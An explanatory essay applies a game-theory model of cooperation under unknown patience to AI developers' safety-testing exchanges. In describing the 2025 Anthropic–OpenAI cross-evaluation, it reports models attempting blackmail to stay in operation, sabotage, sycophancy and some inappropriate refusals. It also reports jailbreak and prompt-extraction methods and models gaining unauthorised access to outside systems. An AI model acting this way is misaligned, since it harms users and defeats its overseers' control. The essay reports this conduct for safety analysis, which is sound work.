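# Safety-testing cooperation between AI developers who do not know each other's planning horizons

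## The question and the case where everything is known

In safety-testing cooperation, companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) test one another's systems, share what they learn about the dangers, or hold to a common testing standard. Each company gives something up to take part. Some developers have already tested each other's models, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

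Suppose two AI developers each decide every few months whether to run a costly set of safety tests and share the results with the other. Both would gain if both kept testing and sharing for years, but either could gain more in the short run by taking the other's results and skipping its own tests. A company that plans far ahead may accept the cost to get later benefits, while one that needs a visible lead before its next funding round may not. Neither developer knows how far ahead the other plans.

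Can the two developers still cooperate under that uncertainty? If so, do they cooperate in nearly all the cases where they would have if they fully knew each other's plans? These are separate questions, since uncertainty could prevent much of the cooperation without preventing all of it.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a close counterpart to this problem. In a master's thesis at Tel Aviv University, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor (2010) asked when two players can cooperate if each knows its own patience but is unsure of the other's. Maor and the thesis supervisor, Solan, developed the work into a journal article of the same title (Maor and Solan, 2015). Both texts study abstract players and do not mention AI, so applying their results to AI developers is an analogy. It holds only to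 the extent that real developers' horizons, aims and ways of watching one another resemble those of the players, which has to be tested against evidence.

### The payoffs in one round

Maor and Solan use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Here a developer cooperates if it runs the tests and shares the results, and otherwise defects. Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff, conventionally written as a letter.

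| Payoff | This developer | The other developer | What the payoff stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | Defects | Cooperates | It receives the other's findings free, saves the cost of testing and releases sooner |
| R = 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | It pays for tests, receives the other's findings and faces a lower risk of accidents |
| P = 1 | Defects | Defects | It saves the cost of testing but gains no lead, and both developers release riskier systems |
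| S = 0 | Cooperates | Defects | It pays for tests, gives its findings away and falls behind |

The translation draws on *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which applies a similar table to AI companies. Responsible development, as they describe it, takes money and staff for testing and may keep a company from being first to market. They also explain why P should lie below R. If every company cuts its safety work, each keeps roughly the same place in the race, but all of them have more dangerous products.

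The numbers have no unit. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of their order, T > R > P > S. Theorists often also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here 6 exceeds 4. Researchers disagree about whether this order fits AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to interpreting the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual unsafe play has a higher single-round payoff than mutual safe play.

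If the developers meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A developer that defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

### Patience and the threshold of one third

Repetition changes this, because a developer that defects today may be worse off later. In each round of the game, both developers act, and then each sees what the other did. The rounds continue without a fixed end.

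To add up payoffs that arrive at different times, a player needs a rate of exchange between them. The discount factor, written λ, is the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With λ = 0.5, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 1.5 now, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that counts as 0.75. A higher λ means more patience. In general, a payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth

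1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

A strategy specifies what a player will do after anything that may have happened so far. The most important strategy here is grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects once and to defect forever after that. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for either player.

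Now suppose that both developers play grim trigger and that each knows the other's λ. If a developer goes along with the arrangement it receives 3 in every round, which is worth

3/(1 − λ).

If it defects in the opening round it receives 4 at once. The other developer then defects forever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, so every later round pays 1. Those later rounds start one round from now and are together worth λ/(1 − λ). Defecting is therefore worth

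4 + λ/(1 − λ).

Cooperation holds if 3/(1 − λ) is at least as large as 4 + λ/(1 − λ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − λ gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − λ) + λ, or 3 ≥ 4 − 3λ, and so

λ ≥ 1/3.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Defecting gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The later rounds have a combined weight of λ/(1 − λ), which is 1/2 when λ = 1/3, so the gain and the loss cancel. Waiting until a later round to defect does not help either, because as long as both developers have cooperated, each faces the same comparison in every round.

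For example, with λ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 3/0.75 = 4, while defecting is worth 4 + 0.25/0.75, or about 4.33, so the developer defects. With λ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 1 = 5, so the developer cooperates.

With these payoffs, no other threat could deter a less patient developer from defecting. A developer that always defects gets at least 1 in every round whatever the other does, and grim trigger already limits it to 1 in every round after its first defection. Maor and Solan point out that tit-for-tat, a milder strategy that copies the other player's last move, also deters defection in this game when λ is at least 1/3.

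The same steps with letters in place of numbers start from R/(1 − λ) ≥ T + λP/(1 − λ) and end at

λ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-round gain from defecting. The denominator is the difference between a defector's payoff in its best round and its payoff in each round of punishment that follows. If skipping the tests brought a larger head start, say T = 5, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also rise to 1/2 if T stayed at 4 and the payoff from mutual neglect rose to P = 2, because the threat of punishment would then deter a developer less.

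S does not appear in the formula, because no one in the calculation ever cooperates alone. A developer either cooperates with a cooperator, defects against a cooperator, or defects against a defector. In Maor's variant of the game, cooperating alone has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and the threshold stays at 1/3. This is peculiar to the full-information case. Askell and colleagues list five things that help AI companies to cooperate: trust that the other will do the same, a large shared gain, a small loss from being let down, a small gain from letting the other down, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The shared gain, the gain from betrayal and the shared loss correspond to R, T and P, which are all in the formula. Trust and the loss from being let down are absent, because each developer already knows what the other will do.

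Cooperation requires both developers to have a discount factor, λ, of at least 1/3. Suppose one has λ = 0.9 and the other has λ = 0.25. The impatient developer will defect at once. The patient one knows this, so it has no reason to run tests in the opening round and defects too. Maor and Solan state the general result for players who each either follow grim trigger or always defect. If the discount factors are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then in equilibrium either both cooperate or neither does, and they can cooperate only if both meet the threshold. In the most cooperative equilibrium under full information, both developers therefore cooperate whenever both meet the threshold, and this is the benchmark for measuring how much cooperation is lost to uncertainty.

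### Patience permits cooperation without guaranteeing it

Above the threshold, cooperation is one equilibrium among others. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are. If the other developer is going to defect in every round, running the tests and sharing the results gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1 and brings no later benefit. Two developers with λ = 0.99 could therefore keep defecting indefinitely, each responding sensibly to the other. Proving that both are patient enough shows that cooperation can last once both expect it, but doesn't explain how they come to expect it.

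Laboratory experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the subjects played it repeatedly, with a known probability that another round would follow, which corresponds to λ. From these data they estimated how often people would open with cooperation in a game that Roth and Murnighan had used in 1978, which has the same structure as the 4, 3, 1, 0 game on a different scale and the same threshold of 1/3. Among subjects playing their fifteenth repeated game, the estimate was about 20% at a continuation probability of 0.105, 50% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.895. Patience mattered less in the subjects' first repeated game, where the estimate rose only from 49% to 62% over the same range. Even at 0.5, well above the threshold, only about half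 of the experienced players would have begun by cooperating.

S also matters in practice. The more a subject stood to lose by cooperating alone, the less often subjects cooperated in the opening round, although the statistical support for this is weaker among the most experienced. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that high rates of cooperation emerge only where cooperation is robust to uncertainty about what the other player will do. Their subjects knew the payoffs and the chance of another round, but not which of the possible equilibria the other player had in mind, and that uncertainty was enough to make S affect their decisions.

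Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a similar structure to study two AI firms that choose how fast to develop their models while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper covers the pace of development rather than the sharing of tests. Both firms have the same discount rate, so neither has to guess how patient the other is. If the risk of disaster never gets too high, the firms can keep to a safe pace forever if and only if this is worth at least as much to each of them as an endless race. They enforce the safe pace with a grim trigger, under which both race forever after any departure. For a middle range of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, just as defection and cooperation are above the threshold in the Prisoner's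 Dilemma.

Where the danger is great enough, though, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the better choice in any single round. Patience favours restraint in the model because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks that come late in a race. If the risk is the same however far the models have run ahead of safety, patience does not affect the boundaries between the cases. So the threshold of 1/3, and even the rule that more patience helps, depend on a particular set of payoffs, and a conclusion about real developers cannot rest on that threshold alone.

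Maor and Solan keep the 4, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and the grim trigger but drop the assumption that λ is common knowledge. Each player knows its own discount factor and has only a probabilistic belief about the other's. They show that a simple rule can then fail: a player cooperates in the first round if its own λ is at least 1/3, defects otherwise, and keeps cooperating if the other cooperated too. A patient player who thinks the other is probably impatient does better to defect at the start, since cooperating would most likely lower its payoff and gain it nothing later. How confident it must be before it will cooperate depends on its own λ, and also on S, because it may now end up cooperating alone. The other player is making the same calculation, so a patient developer that believes its rival is patient may still defect because it suspects that the rival doubts its patience.

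## What developers have already tested and shared with one another

How much this doubt matters depends on what a developer stands to lose if its rival does not reciprocate. Developers have already swapped tests and safety information in a few ways, which differ in what each company gave, what it lost by doing so, how much the other company could see, and whether the companies repeated the exchange.

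### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise of 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. They published their findings simultaneously on 27 August, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. All but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer.

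Customers could already use all six models, and OpenAI tested Claude through a public API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Each company also gave the other access that ordinary customers did not have, relaxing some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). These safeguards typically include filters that block a dangerous request before the model answers. The models kept their trained tendency to refuse such requests, which was part of what the companies wanted to test.

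OpenAI's tests fell into four families. One covered the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a model's built-in rules first, then the instructions of whoever deploys the model, then the user's. In one test, the model's instructions contained a secret password and simulated users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In another, users pressed the model over several turns to break an earlier instruction, and the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

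In the jailbreak tests, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as translating it or adding distracting instructions, to see whether a model would answer. The reasoning models resisted most of these attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered more often. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. In a separate test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and withhold the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better on this test than Opus 4 with reasoning on.

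The hallucination tests measured how often a model presents something false as fact. OpenAI asked for details about real people and for short factual answers, without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their false answers rare. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. In the test on real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On the short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

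For the scheming tests, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had designed simulated tasks that give a model an incentive to do something it should not and then lie about it. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that the tool would bring a much better outcome. OpenAI used 13 such environments and ran each task 100 times. Every model's average scheming rate was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and OpenAI found almost no difference overall between its models and Anthropic's.

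Anthropic put more weight on long conversations and simulated work. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes thousands of simulated conversations that Claude-based programs held with the models. Another program investigated each model 50 times without human direction, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic's staff also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care.

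Anthropic judged that none of the models showed egregious misalignment, and o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons or planning terrorist attacks, and often a direct request was enough. All the models flattered users to some degree, and some, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, even endorsed simulated users' delusions. Given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, which Anthropic attributed mainly to their greater general skill at such tasks. In extreme cases designed to provoke refusals, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%.

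Both companies published results in which the other's models did better. Anthropic rated o3 above its own Opus 4, and OpenAI ranked the Claude models first at handling conflicting instructions. In the tutor test, OpenAI left out a type of message that its customers can use to instruct its models, because Claude had no equivalent. GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 with that message, so OpenAI accepted a comparison that made its own model look worse. This is some evidence that the companies were sincere, since either could have chosen tests that favored its own models.

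### What each company could see and what it risked

Each company could see that the other had published a report but, unlike a player in the model, could not be sure how much effort had gone into it. OpenAI used its internal tests with few adjustments and warned against exact comparisons between the companies. Its staff had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The test of conflicting instructions likewise replayed conversations that human testers had found while working with particular OpenAI models, so either set of tests could miss a weakness specific to Claude.

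Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score its test results, which may have introduced a bias. Most of its tests also presented tools to the models in a text format that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do.

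A developer that receives a mild report from its rival therefore can't easily tell whether its model is safe, the tests were a poor fit, or the rival made little effort. In the jailbreak tests, for example, the Claude models would have looked less safe than they were if OpenAI's staff had not checked the automatic grader by hand, and Anthropic might not have known why. Such checking is part of cooperating, and skipping it would be a small defection that is hard to detect from outside.

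Both companies spent staff time and accepted some unflattering publicity, though OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall. Neither company had to reveal a product before release, because all six models were already public. If one company had done its part and the other had published nothing, the first would have lost some work and revealed little that a competitor could not learn as a customer. In the payoff table, S would have been only slightly below P, and T only slightly above R. OpenAI had also superseded its tested models by launching GPT-5 in early August, before the findings were published. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether the same companies would exchange tests of an unreleased model, where a company that cooperated alone could lose much more.

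### The second round that did not happen

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote about making future rounds easier, but no second round appears to have taken place by early December 2026. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, though both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise, according to Techzine.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to another round of testing each other's models in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that September. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives some of the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have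 promised not to keep the other's data.

According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is an investment column that relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so it is a weak source for what happened. Ehsan does offer some plausible reasons why a company might walk away:

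- A rival with privileged access learns where a model is strong and where its safeguards fail.
- The rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation.
- A written warning from a rival creates a record of known risk, which could make the developer liable if it releases the model anyway and harm follows.

The worries about access and distillation are weaker objections to the deal as reported, since it covered only models that customers could already query and barred each side from keeping data. The worry about liability is harder to dismiss. A company that accepts outside warnings acquires a record that its rival avoids by staying out, which would leave a company that cooperates alone worse off than it was in 2025. But nobody outside the companies knows whether this argument played any part. Outsiders also can't tell from the collapse of the talks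 which company withdrew, or whether it was impatient, doubted the other or had cautious lawyers.

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and Tesla, called for rival companies to review one another's most advanced models before release, and suggested a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Regular calls would provide the repeated rounds that the 2025 exercise lacked, and review before release would give the companies more to gain or lose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their planned standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

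### Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have a standing channel for sharing some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It helps identify good safety practices, supports research, and arranges information sharing among companies, governments, universities and civil society. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

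The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as a working jailbreak or training data that an attacker has corrupted. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or access it without authorisation, and members can share details of suspected attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists as examples helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and acting autonomously.

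Slides from the Frontier Model Forum distinguish information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Incident reporting usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage, and mainly involves the company's own teams and the people affected. Neither requires a rival to take part, whereas information sharing can run directly between developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) noted in an issue brief that developers may also voluntarily share information with a government, for instance about a new capability or an early finding from internal tests.

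The exchange is largely confidential. In June 2026 testimony, the Forum's director, Meserole, distinguished between what it publishes on its website and a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats (Meserole, 2026). The public can read about general risks and safety practices, while participants share specific warnings among themselves. There is good reason for this, since a published jailbreak would also help people who want to misuse the models, but it leaves outsiders with little basis for judging how much each company contributes.

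A member that reports a flaw may expose a weakness in its own product, but the others can gain a great deal from the warning. In the 2025 exercise, rephrasing a forbidden request as a question about the past worked at least some of the time on Opus 4, Sonnet 4, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a developer that discovered and shared this trick could have helped its rival as well as itself. Members face a choice like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each could receive such warnings and keep its own discoveries to itself.

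The channel also continues over time, so members can reward one another later for sharing. A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described it as voluntary and reported that the Forum had designed and put in place a system for using it. But each member sees only the warnings that others send, not the ones they withhold. A company that sends nothing for three months may have found nothing or may have decided to stay quiet. The Forum's 2026 brief argued for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that the existing incentives are not yet strong enough.

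### Opening a model to an outside evaluator

Developers have given more sensitive access to bodies that do not compete with them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute gave each model the role of a research assistant in a simulated AI company, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

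Anthropic thus gave the institute access to a model before release, which neither company gave its rival in the 2025 exercise. It probably did so because a government tester has no competing product to improve with what it learns, which lowers the developer's risk. The difference in access to reasoning also shows that the depth of outside testing can vary considerably even within one study, so a rival that hears only that a developer allowed such a test does not know how much the tester could see.

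A developer may benefit from outside testing even if no rival does the same. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It first identified three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan relied on an automated search, which missed some transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for a review by METR, an independent evaluator. A further scan then found a fourth incident, from that January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

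Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that by autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators. Huo also reported doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Both doubts affect how much a rival can learn from a favourable result. An unreliable test or a tester that isn't independent might let a developer appear cooperative while changing little about how it builds its models.

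### Which cases resemble a repeated exchange

The table puts the cases in order of how closely they fit the repeated game, starting with the closest.

| Case | What a rival gives in return | What the rival can see | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings, at its own discretion | What others send, but not what they withhold | Continuous since the 2025 agreement |
| Anthropic–OpenAI exercise | A test for a test | The published findings, and little of the effort behind them | One round, with a second abandoned |
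| Outside evaluators | Nothing directly | Whatever the developer or evaluator publishes | Continuing, but between developer and evaluator |

The order of the top two is debatable. Reciprocity was much clearer in the 2025 exercise, in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published their findings on the same day. But patience can support cooperation only if there may be a later round. The published findings cannot settle whether the companies cooperated because they expected further rounds, or because the burden was so small and the publicity so welcome that the exercise was not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

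The Forum ranks higher because its members can expect to deal with one another again, so their patience can affect what they do. How well the model fits depends on how members respond to a company that contributes nothing. If they would stop sending it warnings, the company loses something by staying silent, and the reasoning behind grim trigger applies in some form. If they would keep sending warnings anyway, a member can benefit without contributing, and even a very patient one has no reason in the model to contribute.

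Outside testing is the form of cooperation least like an exchange between developers. A developer that opens its models to METR or the UK institute may find its own mistakes sooner, as Anthropic did, and it keeps that benefit whatever its competitors do. Testing could become part of an exchange if developers made their openness conditional on one another's. Until then, a developer could find it worthwhile without considering how patient its rivals are.

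## What each developer must believe about the other

A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model, or warns the rival about a newly found flaw, may get nothing in return. If it knew how patient the rival was, it could at least tell whether lasting cooperation was possible. Otherwise it has to act on an estimate, and Maor and Solan work out how high that estimate must be before cooperating is worth the risk.

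### Two strategies and a private discount factor

In the model, a player's beliefs about the other's λ can depend on its own λ, since a patient company might assume its rivals are patient too. These beliefs can also be wrong, and the two players' beliefs need not be consistent with each other.

Each player then either plays grim trigger or always defects. Maor and Solan chose only these two strategies for their simplicity. Grim trigger is the most severe punishment available, so any remaining obstacle to cooperation must come from what the players believe. Maor and Solan acknowledge that other strategies can sometimes bring cooperation in more cases.

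The two strategies differ in their first move, so each developer learns the other's strategy after one round. If both play grim trigger, they test and share in every round, and if both always defect, they never test or share. If only one plays grim trigger, it pays for the tests and shares its findings in the first round, gets nothing in return, and both defect from then on. This outcome can occur in equilibrium because the developers don't know each other's planning horizons, and the risk of it may keep a patient developer from cooperating.

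A state of the world, ω, specifies both discount factors and everything each player believes. The set K_i contains the states in which player i plays grim trigger. A player can act only on what it knows, so K₁ could be "player 1's λ is at least 0.5" but not "player 2's λ is at least 0.5". K₁ and K₂ are a pair of cooperation events if neither player, given its beliefs, can do better by changing its own strategy. The players cooperate throughout the game whenever the actual state is in both sets.

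### How much confidence cooperation requires

Let p be the probability, in one developer's judgement, that its rival will play grim trigger. The developer has two strategies and so does the rival, which makes four possible streams of payoffs. Maor and Solan give them in the appendix to their article:

| This developer | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Plays grim trigger | 3/(1 − λ) | λ/(1 − λ) |
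| Always defects | 4 + λ/(1 − λ) | 1/(1 − λ) |

The left-hand column is the comparison from the full-information case. The top-right entry, λ/(1 − λ), is new. It is the value to a developer of getting 0 in the first round, when it cooperates alone, and 1 in every later round.

If the rival plays grim trigger, cooperating is better than defecting by

G = 3/(1 − λ) − 4 − λ/(1 − λ) = (3λ − 1)/(1 − λ).

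If the rival always defects, cooperating is worse by

1/(1 − λ) − λ/(1 − λ) = 1,

because the developer gets 0 instead of 1 in the opening round and the same as a defector afterwards. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the possible gain, multiplied by its probability, is at least as large as the possible loss multiplied by its own:

p(3λ − 1)/(1 − λ) ≥ 1 − p.

Moving the p on the right to the left gives p × 2λ/(1 − λ) ≥ 1, and so

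p ≥ f = (1 − λ)/(2λ).

This f is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which a developer with that λ will cooperate.

| λ | G, the gain if the rival cooperates | Loss if it defects | f, the belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 1 | 0.06 |

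A more patient developer needs less confidence in its rival because it gains more from successful cooperation, while misplaced trust still loses it only one bad round. With λ = 0.4, a developer risks 1 to gain a third, so it must think cooperation at least three times as likely as defection. With λ = 0.9, it risks 1 to gain 17, so about a 6% chance of cooperation is enough. At λ = 1/3, it must be certain that its rival will cooperate. Below 1/3, the required probability exceeds 1, so the developer defects whatever it believes.

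The payoff S, which had no effect on the full-information threshold, matters here. With letters in place of numbers, the loss from cooperating alone is P − S, and the belief threshold is

f = (P − S)/(P − S + G).

A developer with λ = 0.5 has G = 1. If cooperating alone would leave it only slightly worse off, with S = 0.75, it would need only a 20% chance that its rival will cooperate. That is closer to the 2025 exercise, in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that were already public. If cooperating alone meant exposing an unreleased product and S fell to −2, the developer would need a 75% chance. The same two companies, with the same patience and the same opinion of each other, could therefore reasonably agree to one kind of test and refuse the other. In his thesis, Maor considers the extreme case where S equals P, so that cooperating alone leaves a developer no worse off. A developer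 with λ of at least 1/3 then has no reason to hold back, however much it doubts its rival.

People in experiments respond to this threshold. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) uses an equivalent measure, the "basin of attraction" of always defecting, which reduces to (1 − λ)/(2λ) for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. It analyzes the sixteenth to twentieth repeated games of 996 participants in 18 experimental treatments, using data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had pooled. Cooperation was consistently low in treatments where the threshold was above 1/2, and increased as the threshold fell below that. In the running example, the threshold is 1/2 when λ is 1/2, so when λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is possible in theory but experienced players rarely achieve it.

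These results are good evidence that people weigh the risk of cooperating alone roughly as the formula requires. They are weaker evidence about developers, which, unlike the participants, must also guess their rival's λ.

### Three conditions for an equilibrium

The threshold tells one developer how to respond to a given p. But p depends on the rival's strategy, and the rival is responding to the first developer, so the two sets K₁ and K₂ have to fit together. Theorem 3.2 in Maor and Solan's article gives the exact requirements. Write Λ_i for the states in which player i's discount factor is at least 1/3, and P_i(K_j | ω) for the probability that player i, in state ω, gives to the other player's cooperating. Then K₁ and K₂ are a pair of cooperation events if and only if, for each player:

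- (a) K_i ⊆ Λ_i. A player cooperates only if it is patient enough to cooperate under full information.
- (b) P_i(K_j | ω) ≥ f_i(ω) for every ω in K_i. Whenever a player is meant to cooperate, it is confident enough that the other will.
- (c) P_i(K_j | ω) ≤ f_i(ω) for every ω outside K_i. Whenever a player is meant to defect, it has enough doubt that the other will cooperate.

The patience condition, (a), follows from the confidence condition, (b), because f is above 1 for any developer with λ below 1/3. The doubt condition, (c), is easy to overlook. Suppose a proposed equilibrium requires a developer with λ = 0.75 to defect, but the developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability 0.3. Cooperating is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.7 to the developer, and defecting is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9. The developer will cooperate, so the proposed equilibrium fails. A patient developer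 can defect in equilibrium only if it thinks its rival is quite unlikely to cooperate, and the more patient the developer is, the less likely it must think this is.

The proof of the theorem covers every way a player might depart from its strategy. A player meant to cooperate could defect at the start, which the confidence condition rules out. It could also defect later, but by then the other player has shown it is playing grim trigger, so the choice is the same as under full information and patience is enough to deter defection. A player meant to defect could play grim trigger instead, which the doubt condition rules out.

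The remaining option is bluffing, which means cooperating for a while and then defecting. Maor shows that the value of a bluff either rises or falls steadily with its length, so only the shortest bluff needs to be compared with endless cooperation. Against a rival playing grim trigger, a one-round bluff gives up 1 in the opening round and gets 4 instead of 1 in the next, a gain worth 3λ today. In this game, an impatient developer, with λ below 1/3, therefore loses by pretending to be patient for a round, because 3λ is less than 1. For a developer with λ above 1/3, continuing to cooperate is at least as good as ending the bluff.

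The doubt condition applies because equilibrium requires each player to expect what the other will actually do. Game theorists also use a weaker standard, which calls a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some defensible expectation about the other player. Maor and Solan point out that the doubt condition no longer applies under this standard, since a player can always defend defecting by expecting the other to defect. So two patient developers that both defect may each be reasoning correctly from a false expectation.

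### Why beliefs about beliefs matter

Here, p is the probability that the rival will cooperate. It can differ from the probability that the rival is patient, because a patient rival may not cooperate.

Suppose that Developer A has λ = 0.75 and is certain that Developer B has λ = 0.5. They could cooperate under full information, and A needs only a one-in-six chance that B will cooperate to do so itself. But A also believes that B sees only a 40% chance that A is patient. B needs a 50% chance that A is patient before it will cooperate, so A expects B to defect, and defects too. Even if B knows how patient A is, B also has reason to defect if it suspects that A has this worry. Doubt at any level can be enough to stop two patient developers from cooperating, whether it is about the rival's patience, the rival's opinion of one's own patience, or what the rival thinks one thinks of it.

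Cooperation therefore requires an endless series of beliefs, which Maor and Solan combine into one concept, common f-belief. An event is common f-belief if each player gives it at least their own threshold probability, gives at least that same probability to both players doing so, and so on without end. They adapted this from common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define common p-belief in the same layered way, but with one fixed probability p for everybody. In common f-belief, the threshold depends on each player's patience. At every level, a developer with λ = 0.9 needs a probability of only about 6%, while one with λ = 0.4 needs 75%.

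Nobody could check infinitely many levels of belief one at a time, but an equivalent definition makes this unnecessary. Kajii and Morris call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, each person gives it a probability of at least p. Each person then also gives a probability of at least p to the others doing so, and so on at every level, so the event is common p-belief whenever it occurs. For instance, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings on the same day in 2025, neither could seriously doubt that the other knew that both had published. A company's private decision about how long it will wait for a return is not evident in this way, because a rival can easily miss it.

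The confidence condition works similarly. If each developer, whenever it is in its own cooperation event, assigns at least its threshold probability to the other's, then the requirements at every higher level of belief are also met. Theorem 3.2 can therefore replace an infinite list of requirements with three conditions.

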